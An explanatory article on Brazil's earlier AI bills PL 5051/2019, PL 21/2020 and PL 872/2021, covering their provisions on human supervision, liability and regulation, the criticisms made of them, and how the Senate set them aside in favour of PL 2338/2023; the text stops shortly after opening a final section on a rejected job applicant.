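# Brazil's earlier AI bills: PL 5051/2019, PL 21/2020 and PL 872/2021

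## What were the earlier bills, and what did the two Senate texts propose?

Between 2019 and 2021, members of Brazil's Congress introduced three short bills that would have set general rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Two came from senators and one from a member of the Chamber of Deputies. None became law. On 10 December 2024, the Senate approved a longer, later AI bill, PL 2338/2023, and archived all three.

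PL stands for *projeto de lei*, an ordinary bill, which Brazilians cite by number and year of introduction. A bill can start in either house of Congress, the Chamber of Deputies or the Federal Senate, but must pass both before it goes to the president. PL 21/2020 started in the Chamber, which passed it in September 2021 and sent it to the Senate, as Congresso em Foco's *Câmara aprova auxílio social para gás de cozinha* reported. PL 2338/2023 started in the Senate and then went to the Chamber, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024).

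A rapporteur (*relator*) reports on each bill and drafts the version that colleagues vote on. Often that version is a substitute (*substitutivo*), an amendment that replaces the whole text. When several bills cover related subjects, the Senate can order joint processing (*tramitação conjunta*), so that one rapporteur examines them all. If the Senate then approves one text, it can declare the others moot (*prejudicado*), which archives them without a separate vote.

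It is misleading to say that the earlier bills were "merged", because the Senate processed them jointly without combining their texts. Correio Braziliense (2025) reported that the Senate's text took in passages from seven other bills, including PL 21/2020. The Senate declared the same number of bills moot on 10 December 2024, according to the official log of one of them, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 872, de 2021* (2021). The log lists by number the amendments that the Senate's AI committee accepted in whole or in part, but for the seven bills it records only the committee's recommendation to declare them moot. A committee agenda from June 2024, Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024), also lists each bill separately, with its own number and author, under the heading of joint processing. The later text may well have borrowed ideas from the three earlier bills, since the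 Senate had asked a commission of jurists to prepare a substitute with them in view.

The three bills were:

- PL 5051/2019, by Senator Styvenson Valentim (Podemos, Rio Grande do Norte), introduced on 16 September 2019;
- PL 21/2020, by Deputy Eduardo Bismarck (PDT, Ceará), introduced in February 2020;
- PL 872/2021, by Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo (MDB, Paraíba), introduced on 12 March 2021.

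Bismarck's bill, which also set out principles and guidelines for AI, soon drew the most attention. In *Panorama da regulação da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, the legal researchers Parentoni, Valentini and Alves (2020) judged it more complete and technically precise than the 2019 Senate proposals, but still in need of work.

### PL 5051/2019

According to Parentoni and colleagues, Brazil had no significant proposal for regulating AI until August 2019. That changed with *Bill of Law No. 5051 of 2019* (Valentim, 2019), which has only seven articles, followed by a justification of about a page.

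Article 1 confines the law to principles for the use of AI in Brazil. Article 2 starts from the idea that AI is a technology for serving people and improving human well-being, and it adds five foundations:

- respect for human dignity, freedom, democracy and equality;
- respect for human rights, plurality and diversity;
- protection of privacy and personal data;
- transparency, reliability and the possibility of auditing systems;
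- human supervision.

Under article 3, the law's aim is to promote economic development and the value of human work, and to keep the two in harmony.

Most of this seems unlikely to have changed much. Peixoto and Coutinho, in *Inteligência artificial e regulação*, asked whether Brazil needed a bill to establish that AI must respect dignity, freedom, democracy and equality, values the constitution already protects.

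Article 4 begins by stating that AI-based decision systems "will always be auxiliary to human decision-making". Its first paragraph requires a form of human supervision suited to the type, gravity and implications of the decision. Its second paragraph places civil liability, the duty to compensate for damage, on the system's supervisor. Valentim explained in the justification that he wanted to settle any doubt about who is liable for damage, and that it would always be the human supervisor.

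The remaining articles mostly concern the state. Article 5 sets four guidelines for the federal government, the states, the Federal District and the municipalities: promoting education that prepares people to live with AI, creating policies to protect and train workers, ensuring that Brazil adopts AI gradually, and regulating its applications proactively. Under Article 6, public bodies should seek quality and efficiency when they use AI in public services. Article 7 would have brought the law into force 45 days after publication.

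Valentim's bill included no fines or other penalties, named no regulator and did not define AI. He presented it as the minimum regulation needed for a safe transition and said he did not want to hold back the technology.

### How well article 4 fits the technology

Parentoni and colleagues reviewed the bill article by article. They found some merit in the text and approved of legislating by principle, because detailed rules soon become outdated when a technology changes quickly. But they concluded overall that the bill contained legal errors and did not reflect how AI works in practice. They considered article 4 the most open to criticism.

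Their argument depends on how much of a decision a system takes over. A phone assistant that lists nearby restaurants only supplies information. Medical software may suggest treatments but leave the choice to the doctor. An online bank's software sets and adjusts customers' credit limits with no person involved, and a self-driving car steers itself. If AI must always be auxiliary, they argued, the bank's software and the car would be illegal, and Brazil would fall behind countries that permit such systems. The rule would also defeat the purpose of machines built to take over unhealthy or dangerous work.

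Most of this matches the wording of article 4, but the researchers overstate one point. They describe the bill as requiring human supervision of all systems equally, whereas the article scales supervision to the decision involved. A bank could have argued that checking a sample of credit limits every month was enough supervision. But this scaling doesn't apply to the "always" in the opening sentence, which has no exception for small or routine decisions, and a credit limit that software sets alone is not auxiliary to anyone's decision. The self-driving car is even harder to fit under the rule, since no passenger can approve each turn of the wheel. Valentim may have intended something milder, and judges would have had to choose between that intention and the text. In his justification, he wrote of guarding against the mistakes of an automated system, which suggests a system that acts while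 a person watches it.

The word "supervisor" is a bigger problem because the bill does not define it. Parentoni and colleagues tested it on several cases. Several programmers may write a piece of software, each doing a separate task without seeing the whole, and the developer may then license it to a company that uses it every day. A manufacturer supplies a phone's voice assistant, but the owner's habits and preferences shape how it behaves, and the owner may sell the phone. A self-driving car combines thousands of components from different makers and may carry many people in a day through a ride-hailing app. The bill does not make clear who would pay in any of these cases. Peixoto and Coutinho pointed to two outcomes that Valentim is unlikely to have wanted. If the user counts as the supervisor, a consumer could owe compensation for damage that a product caused, which would reverse the logic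 of consumer law. Liability could also fall on an employee who operates the employer's system and is the person least able to pay.

Article 4 of Valentim's bill identifies who pays for harm, but it does not say whether the injured person must prove negligence or wrongful conduct. If not, liability would be strict, meaning that whoever caused the harm pays regardless of fault. Parentoni and colleagues asked whether the article amounted to a new and very severe case of strict liability, covering every kind of damage in every context.

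They illustrated the stakes with a self-driving car that has passed more than ten thousand hours of tests. One day the wind blows a plastic bag across the road, and the car mistakes it for a child, swerves and causes an accident. Every component works and nobody has been careless. The researchers argued that if the supervisor has to pay even in this case, developers may hold back useful products or raise their prices to cover remote risks. They also gave the opposing argument, that AI may create risks large enough to justify a severe rule that pushes people to prevent harm. They did not claim to have the answer, and they thought no Brazilian proposal of the time supplied one. The text of article 4 certainly does not supply one, and although the word "always" in the bill's justification suggests strict liability, the justification is not an operative rule.

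Two of their other objections are weaker. They saw a conflict with article 20 of Brazil's general data protection law, which lets people ask for a review of decisions made by software alone. They read the wording at the time as allowing other software to do the review. PL 5051/2019 would have required more human involvement than that, but a company could have obeyed both laws by putting a person in charge of the review, so the conflict is one of policy. They also warned that the guideline on gradual adoption would forbid the rapid, large-scale use of an experimental system for detecting COVID-19. But article 5 lists guidelines for public authorities, and reading one of them as a ban is a stretch.

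Their complaint about the missing definition is easier to accept. A law with a rule as demanding as article 4 needs to define what it covers, because "AI" can mean anything from a chess program to a network of medical devices. Peixoto and Coutinho made the same criticism.

### The companion bill, PL 5691/2019

Valentim introduced a second bill, PL 5691/2019, a few weeks later. It would have created a National Artificial Intelligence Policy to encourage a favourable environment for developing the technology. Peixoto and Coutinho date both bills to 16 September 2019, but the more authoritative official log, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 5691, de 2019* (2019), records that this one was read on 25 October. Peixoto and Coutinho also found that the two bills partly overlapped.

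The Senate sent PL 5691/2019 to its science and technology committee and then to its constitution and justice committee. Senator Rogério Carvalho, the science and technology committee's rapporteur, asked for a public hearing on both of Valentim's bills. His request, Senado Federal's *Requerimento da Comissão de Ciência, Tecnologia, Inovação, Comunicação e Informática n° 79* (2019), lapsed as moot in March 2022. The Senate later processed PL 5691/2019 jointly with the other bills and archived it with them.

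### PL 872/2021

*Projeto de Lei N° 872, de 2021* (Vital do Rêgo, 2021) has a different tone. Its justification opens with economic growth, citing a forecast by the consultancy Accenture that AI could double annual growth rates by 2035 and raise productivity by up to 40 percent. Vital do Rêgo wrote that the bill's principles came from ethical frameworks and guidelines in use around the world, which the bill would bring into Brazilian law. His main sources were the Montreal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI that began at the University of Montreal, and the recommendations of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

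The bill has six articles. Article 1 states the bill's subject, the use of AI in Brazil. Article 2 lists the foundations: respect for ethics, human rights, democratic values and diversity; protection of privacy and personal data; transparent, reliable and secure systems; and guaranteed human intervention "whenever necessary". Article 3 sets the aims: inclusive growth and sustainable development, research and entrepreneurship, and better services for the population.

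Article 4 contains the bill's only direct requirements for AI. Under it, AI "solutions" must:

1. respect people's autonomy;
2. be compatible with social and cultural diversity, and not restrict personal choices of lifestyle;
3. preserve the bonds of solidarity between peoples and between generations;
4. be open to democratic scrutiny, and allow debate and control by the population;
5. contain safety and protection tools that make human intervention possible;
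6. provide decisions that are traceable and free of discriminatory or prejudiced bias;
7. follow governance standards that ensure continuous management and mitigation of the technology's potential risks.

The first four stay close to the Montreal Declaration and are very hard to apply as legal duties. It is unclear, for example, how an inspector would establish that a fraud-detection program preserves solidarity between generations. The last three are closer to things an engineer could build or an auditor could check. The sixth requires decisions free of discriminatory bias, a subject Parentoni and colleagues had found missing from Valentim's bill, but it gives no method or threshold for measuring bias.

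Valentim wanted a person behind every decision, while Vital do Rêgo wanted people to have the tools to step in, and to do so when necessary. His bill did not specify who would decide when it was necessary. The bank's credit software and the self-driving car, which are hard to reconcile with PL 5051/2019, could have operated under PL 872/2021 if a human could take over.

Article 5 again consists of guidelines for all levels of government. Vital do Rêgo kept the gradual adoption of AI from the earlier bill and added a good deal of industrial policy: digital education, training for technology workers, public and private investment in research within Brazil, cooperation between public bodies, industry and research centres, and tax incentives for companies that invest in research and innovation. The bill sets no rate, budget or conditions for the incentives, so no company could have claimed a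 tax break under it. Article 6 would have put the law into force on the day of publication.

The bill contains no definition of AI, no liability rule, no regulator and no sanctions. Article 4 imposes duties on "solutions" without specifying whether the developer, the seller or the user must ensure compliance.

### The amendments of May 2021

PL 872/2021 came close to a vote. The Senate was meeting remotely because of the pandemic, and the bill went to the floor without a committee stage. Senator Eduardo Gomes became its floor rapporteur on 25 May 2021, and the bill was on the agenda for the next day, as the transcript in Senado Federal's *55ª Sessão Deliberativa Remota* (2021) confirms.

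Senators had filed 17 amendments by the deadline of 2 p.m. on 26 May. According to the Senado Federal log, these came from eight senators, and Weverton (PDT, Maranhão) filed six of them. Jean-Paul Prates (PT, Rio Grande do Norte) proposed one on risk assessment. Rogério Carvalho (PT, Sergipe) proposed three, on transparency and explainability, on wider employment policies and on incentives for start-ups. Valentim filed one and asked the Senate to process the bill jointly with his own.

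Senator Eduardo Girão described the amendments more fully when he opened a debate on the bill that July (Senado Federal, *81ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos*, 2021). He said some sought to preserve jobs, restrict false news and hate speech, include people with disabilities, and promote education for young people and adults. Others concerned investment in innovation and public bodies' role in introducing the technology. Still others would have strengthened traceability and transparency, added rules on control of systems' decisions and civil liability for them, or defined AI more precisely.

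Some of the amendments would have filled the most obvious gaps in the text by adding a definition and a liability rule. Others, such as the limits on false news and hate speech, would have extended the six-article bill into one of the most disputed areas of Brazilian politics. The Senate withdrew the bill from the agenda on the same day. The log doesn't include a reason, but Girão said the Senate called the debate because the amendments had widened the proposal considerably.

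### Were the two bills light-touch?

PL 5051/2019 contained no sanctions, but its article 4 would have restricted what AI systems could do and made a particular person liable for their failures. The lawyer Palhares (2023) did not account for this article when he described the bill as one of principles with no specific obligations or sanctions. Calling either Senate text light-touch regulation, meaning rules that leave companies largely free to act, could be misleading because a company can face heavy claims for damages even under a law that contains no fines.

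The label fits PL 872/2021 much better. Suppose a bank's software wrongly cuts a customer's credit limit. Under Valentim's bill, the bank should not have let the software decide alone, and the system's supervisor would be liable for the loss. Under Vital do Rêgo's bill, the bank could have automated the decision as long as a human could intervene and the decision was traceable and unbiased. If the bank failed to meet those conditions, the customer would have had to seek compensation under existing consumer and civil law, because the bill provided none.

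## What did the Chamber of Deputies pass in PL 21/2020, and what was wrong with it?

Eduardo Bismarck introduced PL 21/2020 on 4 February 2020, less than five months after Valentim's first bill. The text that the Chamber passed in September 2021 kept the same number and general aim, but the rapporteur had removed most of the rights and duties in Bismarck's version and added a good deal of her own material. Some of the main criticisms of PL 21/2020 concern only the first version.

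### Bismarck's original bill

*Relatório sobre Inteligência Artificial e o Projeto de Lei 21/20* (2022), by CEST, a research centre at the University of São Paulo, reproduces all 16 articles of the original bill. Article 2 defined an AI system as a computational system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals people set. It distinguished development agents, who plan, build, test or deploy a system, from operation agents, who monitor and run it. "Interested parties" meant everyone involved in or affected by a system, even indirectly.

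Article 7 gave these people rights, which neither Senate bill had done. They could find out which institution was responsible for a system, how it used their sensitive data, and the criteria and procedures behind a result that harmed them, although trade secrets limited this last right. They could ask for this information at any time, and article 8 let them go to court individually or as a group.

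Article 9 listed the duties of development and operation agents:

- name publicly the institution responsible for the system;
- provide the information on criteria and procedures that article 7 promised;
- ensure that the system's data complied with the data protection law;
- deploy a system only after assessing its goals, benefits and risks, and shut it down if human control became impossible;
- answer for the system's decisions, "as the law provides";
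- protect the system against cyberattacks.

PL 21/2020's duty to answer for decisions only referred to existing law, so it did not settle whether an injured person had to prove fault.

The bill also created an AI impact report, which would describe a system's life cycle and the measures for managing its risks. It did not routinely require anyone to produce one, but article 13 let federal, state and municipal authorities request publication of a report if they justified the need. A bank would have had to assess its credit software before using it, but would have published a report only if an authority asked. The bill contained no fines and named no regulator.

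### What Canziani changed

The rapporteur, Luísa Canziani (PTB, Paraná), replaced Bismarck's text with a substitute of ten articles.

| Subject | Bismarck's bill (2020) | Canziani's substitute (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| General principles | Six | Mostly kept, some in weaker wording |
| Promotion of AI | Investment, training, use by government | Kept and expanded |
| Rights on request | Three | Dropped; a narrower transparency principle remains |
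| List of agents' duties | Six | Dropped |
| Impact report | Authorities could request publication | Dropped |
| Labour rights | Among the foundations and principles | Dropped |
| Liability | "As the law provides" | Added: fault-based by default, with exceptions |
| Regulator | None named | Added: existing sector agencies |
| Self-regulation | No provision | Added |
| Copyright | No provision | Added: exception for training AI |

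Some of Canziani's smaller changes also matter. Bismarck's text defined the principle of non-discrimination as the "impossibility" of using systems for discriminatory, unlawful or abusive purposes, and she changed this to mitigating the possibility of such use. She also dropped the word "explainability" and the guarantee that people could trace a system's decisions.

### The route to the vote

The Chamber handled the bill under its urgency procedure, which allows a floor vote before the committees finish their work. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill 21/2020 approved by House of Representatives* lists an approval on 6 July 2021. This was probably the vote on urgency, since the Chamber did not pass the bill until September.

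On 29 September the Chamber passed Canziani's substitute by 413 votes to 15, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's summary, *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian “Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2021). Congresso em Foco reported that the left-wing PSOL was the only party to vote against it. Talíria Petrone (PSOL, Rio de Janeiro) said that the Chamber had not discussed the bill enough or held enough public hearings. PSOL had elected ten deputies in 2018, so some of the 15 votes against probably came from members of other parties.

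The Workers' Party (PT) had asked for a postponement, but Leo de Brito withdrew the request and announced that the party would vote in favour. PT then sought two changes to the text in separate votes and lost both. One would have required an impact study, with a public report, before high-risk AI was developed. Accounts of the other differ. Congresso em Foco describes it as a way for users to take part in preventing discrimination, while TozziniFreire mentions diversity measures in public administration.

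### The Chamber text, article by article

The official text (Câmara dos Deputados, 2023) is dated 30 September 2021, the day after the vote. Under Article 1, the bill sets foundations and principles for developing and applying AI, and guidelines for government.

Article 2 defines an AI system as one that pursues human-defined goals and can learn to perceive, interpret and interact with its external environment. Examples of the techniques it may use include machine learning, systems based on knowledge or logic, and statistical and optimisation methods. The article's final paragraph excludes automation that only follows predefined parameters and cannot learn in this way.

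Sarlet, Corrêa and Oliveira (2022), in *Contribuições escritas a respeito dos Projetos de Lei*, found the bill's definition of AI too restrictive because many systems that specialists call AI do not learn, including the chess computer Deep Blue and some armed drones. The wording supports them, since Article 2 names logic-based systems as AI and then excludes many of them. A bank that cut credit limits with a fixed set of rules could have argued that the law did not apply to it.

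Article 3 sets the objectives, beginning with scientific and technological development. The others include competitiveness, Brazil's place in global value chains, better public services and environmental protection. Article 4 lists 15 foundations, including free enterprise, human rights, data protection and national defence.

The eight principles in article 5 come closest to rules for companies:

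1. AI should seek beneficial results for humanity.
2. Systems that deal with matters concerning people should respect dignity, privacy and fundamental rights.
3. Discriminatory, unlawful or abusive use should become less likely.
4. Developers and operators receive a recommendation to look for unlawful bias and reduce it.
5. People have a right to know when they are talking to a chatbot, who operates a system and, where fundamental rights face a relevant risk, the general criteria by which it works.
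6. Safety measures should manage risks throughout a system's life, as far as is reasonable and economically viable.
7. Developers and operators should document their internal management and take responsibility for results, within the limits of their participation.
8. Training AI on protected works does not infringe copyright if it leaves the owner's normal exploitation of the work unaffected.

The copyright principle would have created an exception to the need for an author's permission. Mayer Brown's *Projeto de Lei sobre o desenvolvimento e aplicação de Inteligência Artificial* notes that Brazil's copyright law had no such exception.

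Article 6 mainly limits the authorities that would regulate AI. They could write specific rules only when "absolutely necessary" to ensure compliance with existing law. They had to keep any intervention proportionate to a system's concrete risks, and weigh those risks against its benefits and the risks of similar systems without AI. Before adopting a rule, they had to gather evidence, consult the public and analyse the rule's likely impact. They were to use flexible methods in low-risk cases. In high-risk cases, they could request information about safety measures, subject to trade secrets. This power is all that remains of Bismarck's impact report, and it does not let the authorities publish anything.

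The bill's rules on impact analysis seem lopsided. The government would have needed an analysis before issuing a rule on recruitment software, but a company could have used the software to reject applicants without one.

Article 7 lists ways for all levels of government to promote AI, including research investment, worker training, new teaching methods, international cooperation and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Like the similar lists in the Senate bills, it sets no budget.

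Article 8 leaves oversight to existing agencies with expertise in each sector, under regulations from the federal executive. These agencies would monitor how organisations managed AI risks, establish "rights, duties and responsibilities", and recognise self-regulatory institutions. The Central Bank would presumably have overseen credit software and the health regulator diagnostic tools. It is less clear who would have overseen recruitment software, which has no obvious sector agency, or a system that companies use in many sectors. The article is also in tension with article 6, which would have let agencies establish only those duties strictly needed to enforce existing laws.

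Article 9 reserves legislation on AI for the federal government by classifying AI systems as information technology, a field that the constitution already assigns to federal law. This would have affected state bills on AI, such as those in Ceará, Paraíba and Minas Gerais that a speaker mentioned at a conference CEST helped to organise. Article 10 would have put the law into force 90 days after publication.

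### Who would have paid for damage

Valentim's bill placed liability on a system's human supervisor. Canziani chose fault-based liability (*responsabilidade subjetiva*), which requires the injured person to prove negligence or wrongful conduct. Article 6, item VI, requires liability rules for developers and operators to rest on fault unless the law provides otherwise ("deverão, salvo disposição legal em contrário, pautar-se na responsabilidade subjetiva"). The English translation, the Chamber of Deputies' *Bill of Law No. 21, of 2020* (2020), uses the literal term "subjective liability".

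The same item requires those rules to consider each party's actual participation, the damage to be prevented or remedied, and how a party can show compliance through reasonable efforts. International standards and best market practices determine which efforts are reasonable.

Two paragraphs of article 6 make exceptions:

- In consumer relations (paragraph 3), the party responsible pays "independentemente de culpa", regardless of fault, within the limit of its actual participation in the harmful event.
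- Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services (paragraph 4), pay for damage that their agents cause to others. They can then recover the money from the person responsible if that person acted intentionally or negligently.

The paragraph on public bodies closely follows a constitutional rule that Brazilian courts already read as imposing strict liability. The consumer paragraph is less generous than it looks, because its limit to "actual participation" might have left a bank's customer to claim separate shares from the bank and the software developer. Brazil's consumer code makes everyone who contributed to the harm jointly liable, so a consumer can claim the full amount from any of them. But the paragraph also requires compliance with that code, and a judge could have relied on this requirement to reject the reading that splits liability.

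The drafting is also odd because the fault rule appears in a list of guidelines for public authorities, while the exceptions read as rules that a court could apply at once. The fault rule's placement makes it an instruction to whoever writes later liability rules, and TozziniFreire's summary treats it that way.

The main objection to fault-based liability is that fault can be hard to prove. In a note on the original bill, Data Privacy Brasil, a data protection school and research association, described the "black box" problem, in which people may know what goes into a system and what comes out but not how it reached the result. If recruitment software wrongly rejected a job applicant, she would probably have to prove negligence, because she is not the company's consumer and a private employer is not the state. The Chamber text would have entitled her at most to the general criteria behind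 the software, excluding any trade secrets.

Parentoni and colleagues used their self-driving car example to make the opposing argument that strict liability may discourage useful products. Even under the Chamber text, a paying passenger could have claimed as a consumer without proving fault. Brazil's civil code also imposes strict liability for inherently risky activities, and the words "unless the law provides otherwise" could have preserved that rule. The objection to "fault-based liability" therefore has merit, but it applies to fewer people than the phrase suggests.

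### Self-regulation and "freedom of business models"

Article 4 lists encouraging self-regulation among the bill's foundations. Companies would regulate themselves by adopting codes of conduct and good-practice guides, which could serve as "indicative" evidence of compliance. The text does not specify who may write a code, require a public body to approve it or attach any consequence to breaking it.

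Following a code would not have given a company immunity, because "indicative" leaves regulators and judges free to disagree. Still, a company that used recruitment software in line with its industry's code could have cited the code in court as proof of reasonable efforts, and the rejected applicant would have had to show that following it was negligent.

Article 4 also lists "freedom of business models" as a foundation, and Brazil's 2014 internet law has almost the same phrase. This freedom applies only where a business model does not conflict with the rest of the bill, so it is not an exemption, but the bill contains few prohibitions that a business model could conflict with. The phrase would mostly have mattered in doubtful cases, where a company could have invoked it against a stricter reading. Consumer, competition and data protection law would have continued to apply, because article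 4 also calls for harmony with them.

### The case for the bill

Bismarck argued that Brazil needed principles early. His justification presented the principles, rights and duties as mandatory and promised an appropriate expansion of AI, with attention to digital security and risk management. This summary comes from *Nota Técnica sobre o Projeto de Lei 21/2020*, which Salomão, Leme and colleagues wrote for a research centre of the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV). They criticised the bill but thought his caution on liability was understandable, because no other country had a detailed legislative proposal on the subject in February 2020.

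Canziani told the Chamber that she had taken risk-based management from the European Union and concepts of AI from the OECD. She argued that failing to pass the bill that day would hold back investment. Her text also reflects the view that rules should fit each sector, which is reasonable given how different a diagnostic tool is from a chatbot.

Her European comparison is only partly accurate. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 matched rules to risk, but it also required documentation, traceability and human oversight, among other things, for high-risk systems. It backed these requirements with fines of up to €30 million or 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Canziani adopted the principle of matching rules to risk, but not the requirements or the fines.

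### The objections, and which text they fit

Data Privacy Brasil and Salomão and colleagues both analysed Bismarck's original bill in 2021, before or around the time Canziani's substitute replaced it. Data Privacy Brasil thought the bill relied too heavily on principles with little binding force and gave nobody the means to enforce them. It wanted a mixture of principles and firmer rules. Salomão and colleagues, by contrast, considered the bill binding, largely because of the duties in article 9, but criticised it for not setting clear responsibilities or penalties.

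Salomão and colleagues are more convincing about the original text, since the duties in Bismarck's bill were real and people could go to court over their rights. Data Privacy Brasil's criticism is stronger against the Chamber's text than it was when written, because Canziani deleted the list of duties and the article on rights. This left companies with mostly a set of principles, one of which is explicitly a recommendation.

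Neither version of PL 21/2020 added penalties, though sector agencies could have used their existing powers and the data protection law has its own fines.

Salomão and colleagues complained that the original bill's transparency provisions did not make clear whether an explanation had to satisfy a specialist or an ordinary citizen, and noted that some models are hard to explain fully. Canziani avoided much of this difficulty by requiring less transparency. She added a clear and useful rule on chatbots, but her version removed the right of people harmed by a system to ask about the criteria and procedures that affected them. They would have had to rely on the data protection law instead.

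Data Privacy Brasil also found the original too focused on economic goals, and the substitute moved further in that direction. Canziani removed the reduction of social and regional inequality from the objectives and added global value chains, though she added environmental protection too. Data Privacy Brasil and Salomão and colleagues had both wanted the bill to define the impact report more fully, but Canziani left the report out.

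The complaint about haste is harder to judge from the bill's wording alone. The bill spent almost 20 months in the Chamber, which is not especially quick, and the Chamber did hear outside experts. Bruno Bioni, the founder of Data Privacy Brasil, and Paulo Curado of the research centre CPQD spoke at a hearing of the science and technology committee. Curado's slides survive under the title *Audiência Pública Projeto de Lei 021/2020 Inteligência Artificial*.

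The final stage was much faster. In a note dated 16 August 2021, Salomão and colleagues called the urgent timetable incompatible with the public debate the subject needed. They contrasted it with the European proposal, which had drawn 1,215 contributions in a public consultation. They examined the 16-article bill, but six weeks later the Chamber passed a ten-article text that added a liability rule and a copyright exception and dropped the impact report. Sarlet and colleagues reviewed the Chamber's text and, in comments sent to the Senate's commission of jurists in June 2022, also recorded concern about the lack of broad debate.

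Confusion between the versions lasted into 2022. CEST's April 2022 report still presents Bismarck's original as the bill under discussion, and one chapter criticizes the lack of liability rules. That was a fair criticism of the original, but the Chamber had passed a liability rule seven months earlier.

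## Why did the Senate choose another text, and what became of the earlier ones?

The Senate never voted separately on the Chamber text of PL 21/2020. It kept the bill for almost three years and then approved a different bill that the Senate president had introduced in 2023.

### From three bills to ten

On 3 February 2022 the Senate formally received PL 21/2020 and ordered that it be processed jointly with PL 5051/2019 and PL 872/2021. This chronology comes mainly from the Senate's official log, *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020*.

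Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, set up a commission of jurists (CJSUBIA) to draft a substitute for the three bills. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. The commission worked from 30 March to 7 December 2022. In his report, *Parecer* (2024), Senator Eduardo Gomes, who later became rapporteur for all the bills, counted 54 speakers at its hearings, 103 written submissions and another 24 speakers at an international seminar.

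The jurists' report runs to more than 900 pages and includes a draft law. The Senate attached the report to the three bills on 8 December 2022, and a senator could then have offered the draft as a substitute to PL 21/2020, the Chamber's bill. Instead, Pacheco introduced most of the draft in May 2023 as a new bill, PL 2338/2023. This was probably the decisive step, because a substitute would have kept the Chamber's bill under consideration with its old number, whereas the new bill competed with it.

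The group of bills kept changing after that:

- On 16 August 2023 the Senate joined six bills and sent them to a new temporary committee on AI (CTIA). The additions were PL 2338/2023, Valentim's companion bill PL 5691/2019, and a bill on using AI to recreate the images and voices of dead people.
- On 21 February 2024 it added four more, on advertising, criminal penalties, general principles, and AI in medicine and law.
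- On 26 June 2024 it detached the bills on advertising and criminal penalties at the request of their author, Chico Rodrigues. Eight remained.

Gomes became rapporteur a week after the CTIA received the bills. In his first report, on 7 June 2024, he recommended approving a substitute version of PL 2338/2023 and declaring the other bills moot. He revised the substitute several times but never changed that recommendation.

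The committee postponed its vote in July. Brasil de Fato attributed an earlier failed attempt to lobbying by technology companies and industry, and to resistance from the right. The committee approved the substitute on 5 December 2024 after a deal between the parties, using a symbolic vote, which records no individual positions (Brasil de Fato, 2024). Five days later the full Senate passed the text and archived the seven other bills as moot.

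### The reasons for a new text

Pacheco had asked the jurists for a replacement, so they did not start by asking whether PL 21/2020 was good enough to pass. They argued that the new law could both protect people affected by AI and give companies legal certainty. Pacheco made the same argument in his justification for PL 2338/2023, where he rejected the idea that Brazil must trade rights for innovation. Gomes summarised the jurists' report in similar terms, adding its call for transparency, accountability and oversight involving several sectors.

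Gomes wrote that he chose PL 2338/2023 because it was the most comprehensive of the bills, combining general principles with specific rules. He described the three earlier bills as essentially statements of principle and said the new bill would put those principles into practice.

He also argued that the law had to distinguish between uses of AI according to their risk. Spell-checkers and antivirus programs pose little risk and need no special rules, but software that selects students or decides who receives public benefits can do serious harm. None of the three earlier bills made this distinction.

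This reasoning applies well to PL 872/2021, which had no means of enforcement. It applies fairly well to PL 21/2020, although the Chamber's fault rule was more than a principle. It applies least to PL 5051/2019, whose article 4 would have restricted how companies used AI and specified who was liable for damage.

Canziani, the rapporteur of the Chamber text, later gave another reason, telling Congresso em Foco (2025) that the Chamber had written its bill before generative AI (systems that produce text or images) became part of the debate. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, more than a year after the Chamber's vote. The jurists had almost finished by then too, so timing alone does not explain why their approach was so different, though it helps explain why Gomes added a section on generative AI in 2024.

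### Did the Chamber's bill have precedence?

Article 260 of the Senate's internal rules gives a Chamber bill precedence over a Senate bill when the two are processed jointly. It also gives an older bill precedence over a newer one, unless the newer one covers the subject more broadly. Gomes's argument about comprehensiveness would fit that exception. But the exception applies to the age rule, and PL 21/2020 also had a claim to precedence because it came from the Chamber.

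When Gomes explained his choice, he acknowledged that the Chamber had already approved a bill, and added that deputies were still debating the subject and introducing new ones. He did not explain why a newer Senate bill should replace a text that the Chamber had passed by a huge majority.

The documents list the bills in different orders. Gomes's June report names PL 21/2020 first in its heading, while the committee's agenda for 18 June 2024, published by Senado Federal, lists PL 21/2020 beneath the lead item, PL 2338/2023.

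None of this shows that the Senate acted unlawfully. Precedence affects which bill senators consider first but does not oblige them to approve it. The full Senate can also vote to give another bill preference. The log of PL 21/2020 records no request for preference on 10 December. After the parties made a deal, nobody may have had an interest in insisting on the rule.

### What the Senate approved

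The Senate text covers much more than any of the earlier bills. It bans uses of "excessive risk", such as systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways. It lists high-risk uses, which carry extra duties, and sets lighter rules for most other systems. Developers or companies that put a high-risk system on the market must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of the system's risks to people's rights and the measures to reduce them.

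A network called the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA) would enforce the law. The data protection authority, ANPD, would coordinate it, and agencies such as the Central Bank would keep control of their own sectors.

| | PL 5051/2019 | PL 21/2020 (Chamber text) | PL 872/2021 | Senate text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | None; supervision varies with the decision | No fixed classes; authorities weigh concrete risks | None | Excessive risk (banned), high risk (extra duties), other systems |
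| Rights of affected people | None listed | Limited information, as a principle | None listed | Information and non-discrimination for all; explanation, challenge and human review for high-risk systems |
| Liability | The human supervisor; need for fault unclear | Fault-based by default; strict for consumers and public services | No rule | Existing civil and consumer law, with help in proving a claim |
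| Regulator | None | Existing sector agencies | None | ANPD, with sector agencies |
| Sanctions | None | None added | None | Warnings, suspension, and fines of up to 2% of turnover in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per infraction |

The Senate text's liability rule is milder than the one in Pacheco's 2023 bill, which made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems strictly liable for damage. The Senate text leaves liability to Brazil's civil code, consumer code and other existing laws. Judges must consider a system's autonomy and degree of risk when they decide which rule applies. They must also reverse the burden of proof if the injured person is at a disadvantage, or if the way the system works would make the claim too hard to prove.

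### One rejected job applicant

If an employer's AI screening software wrongly rejects a qualified candidate, she can already ask for a review under Brazil's data protection law. The four texts would have added different things.

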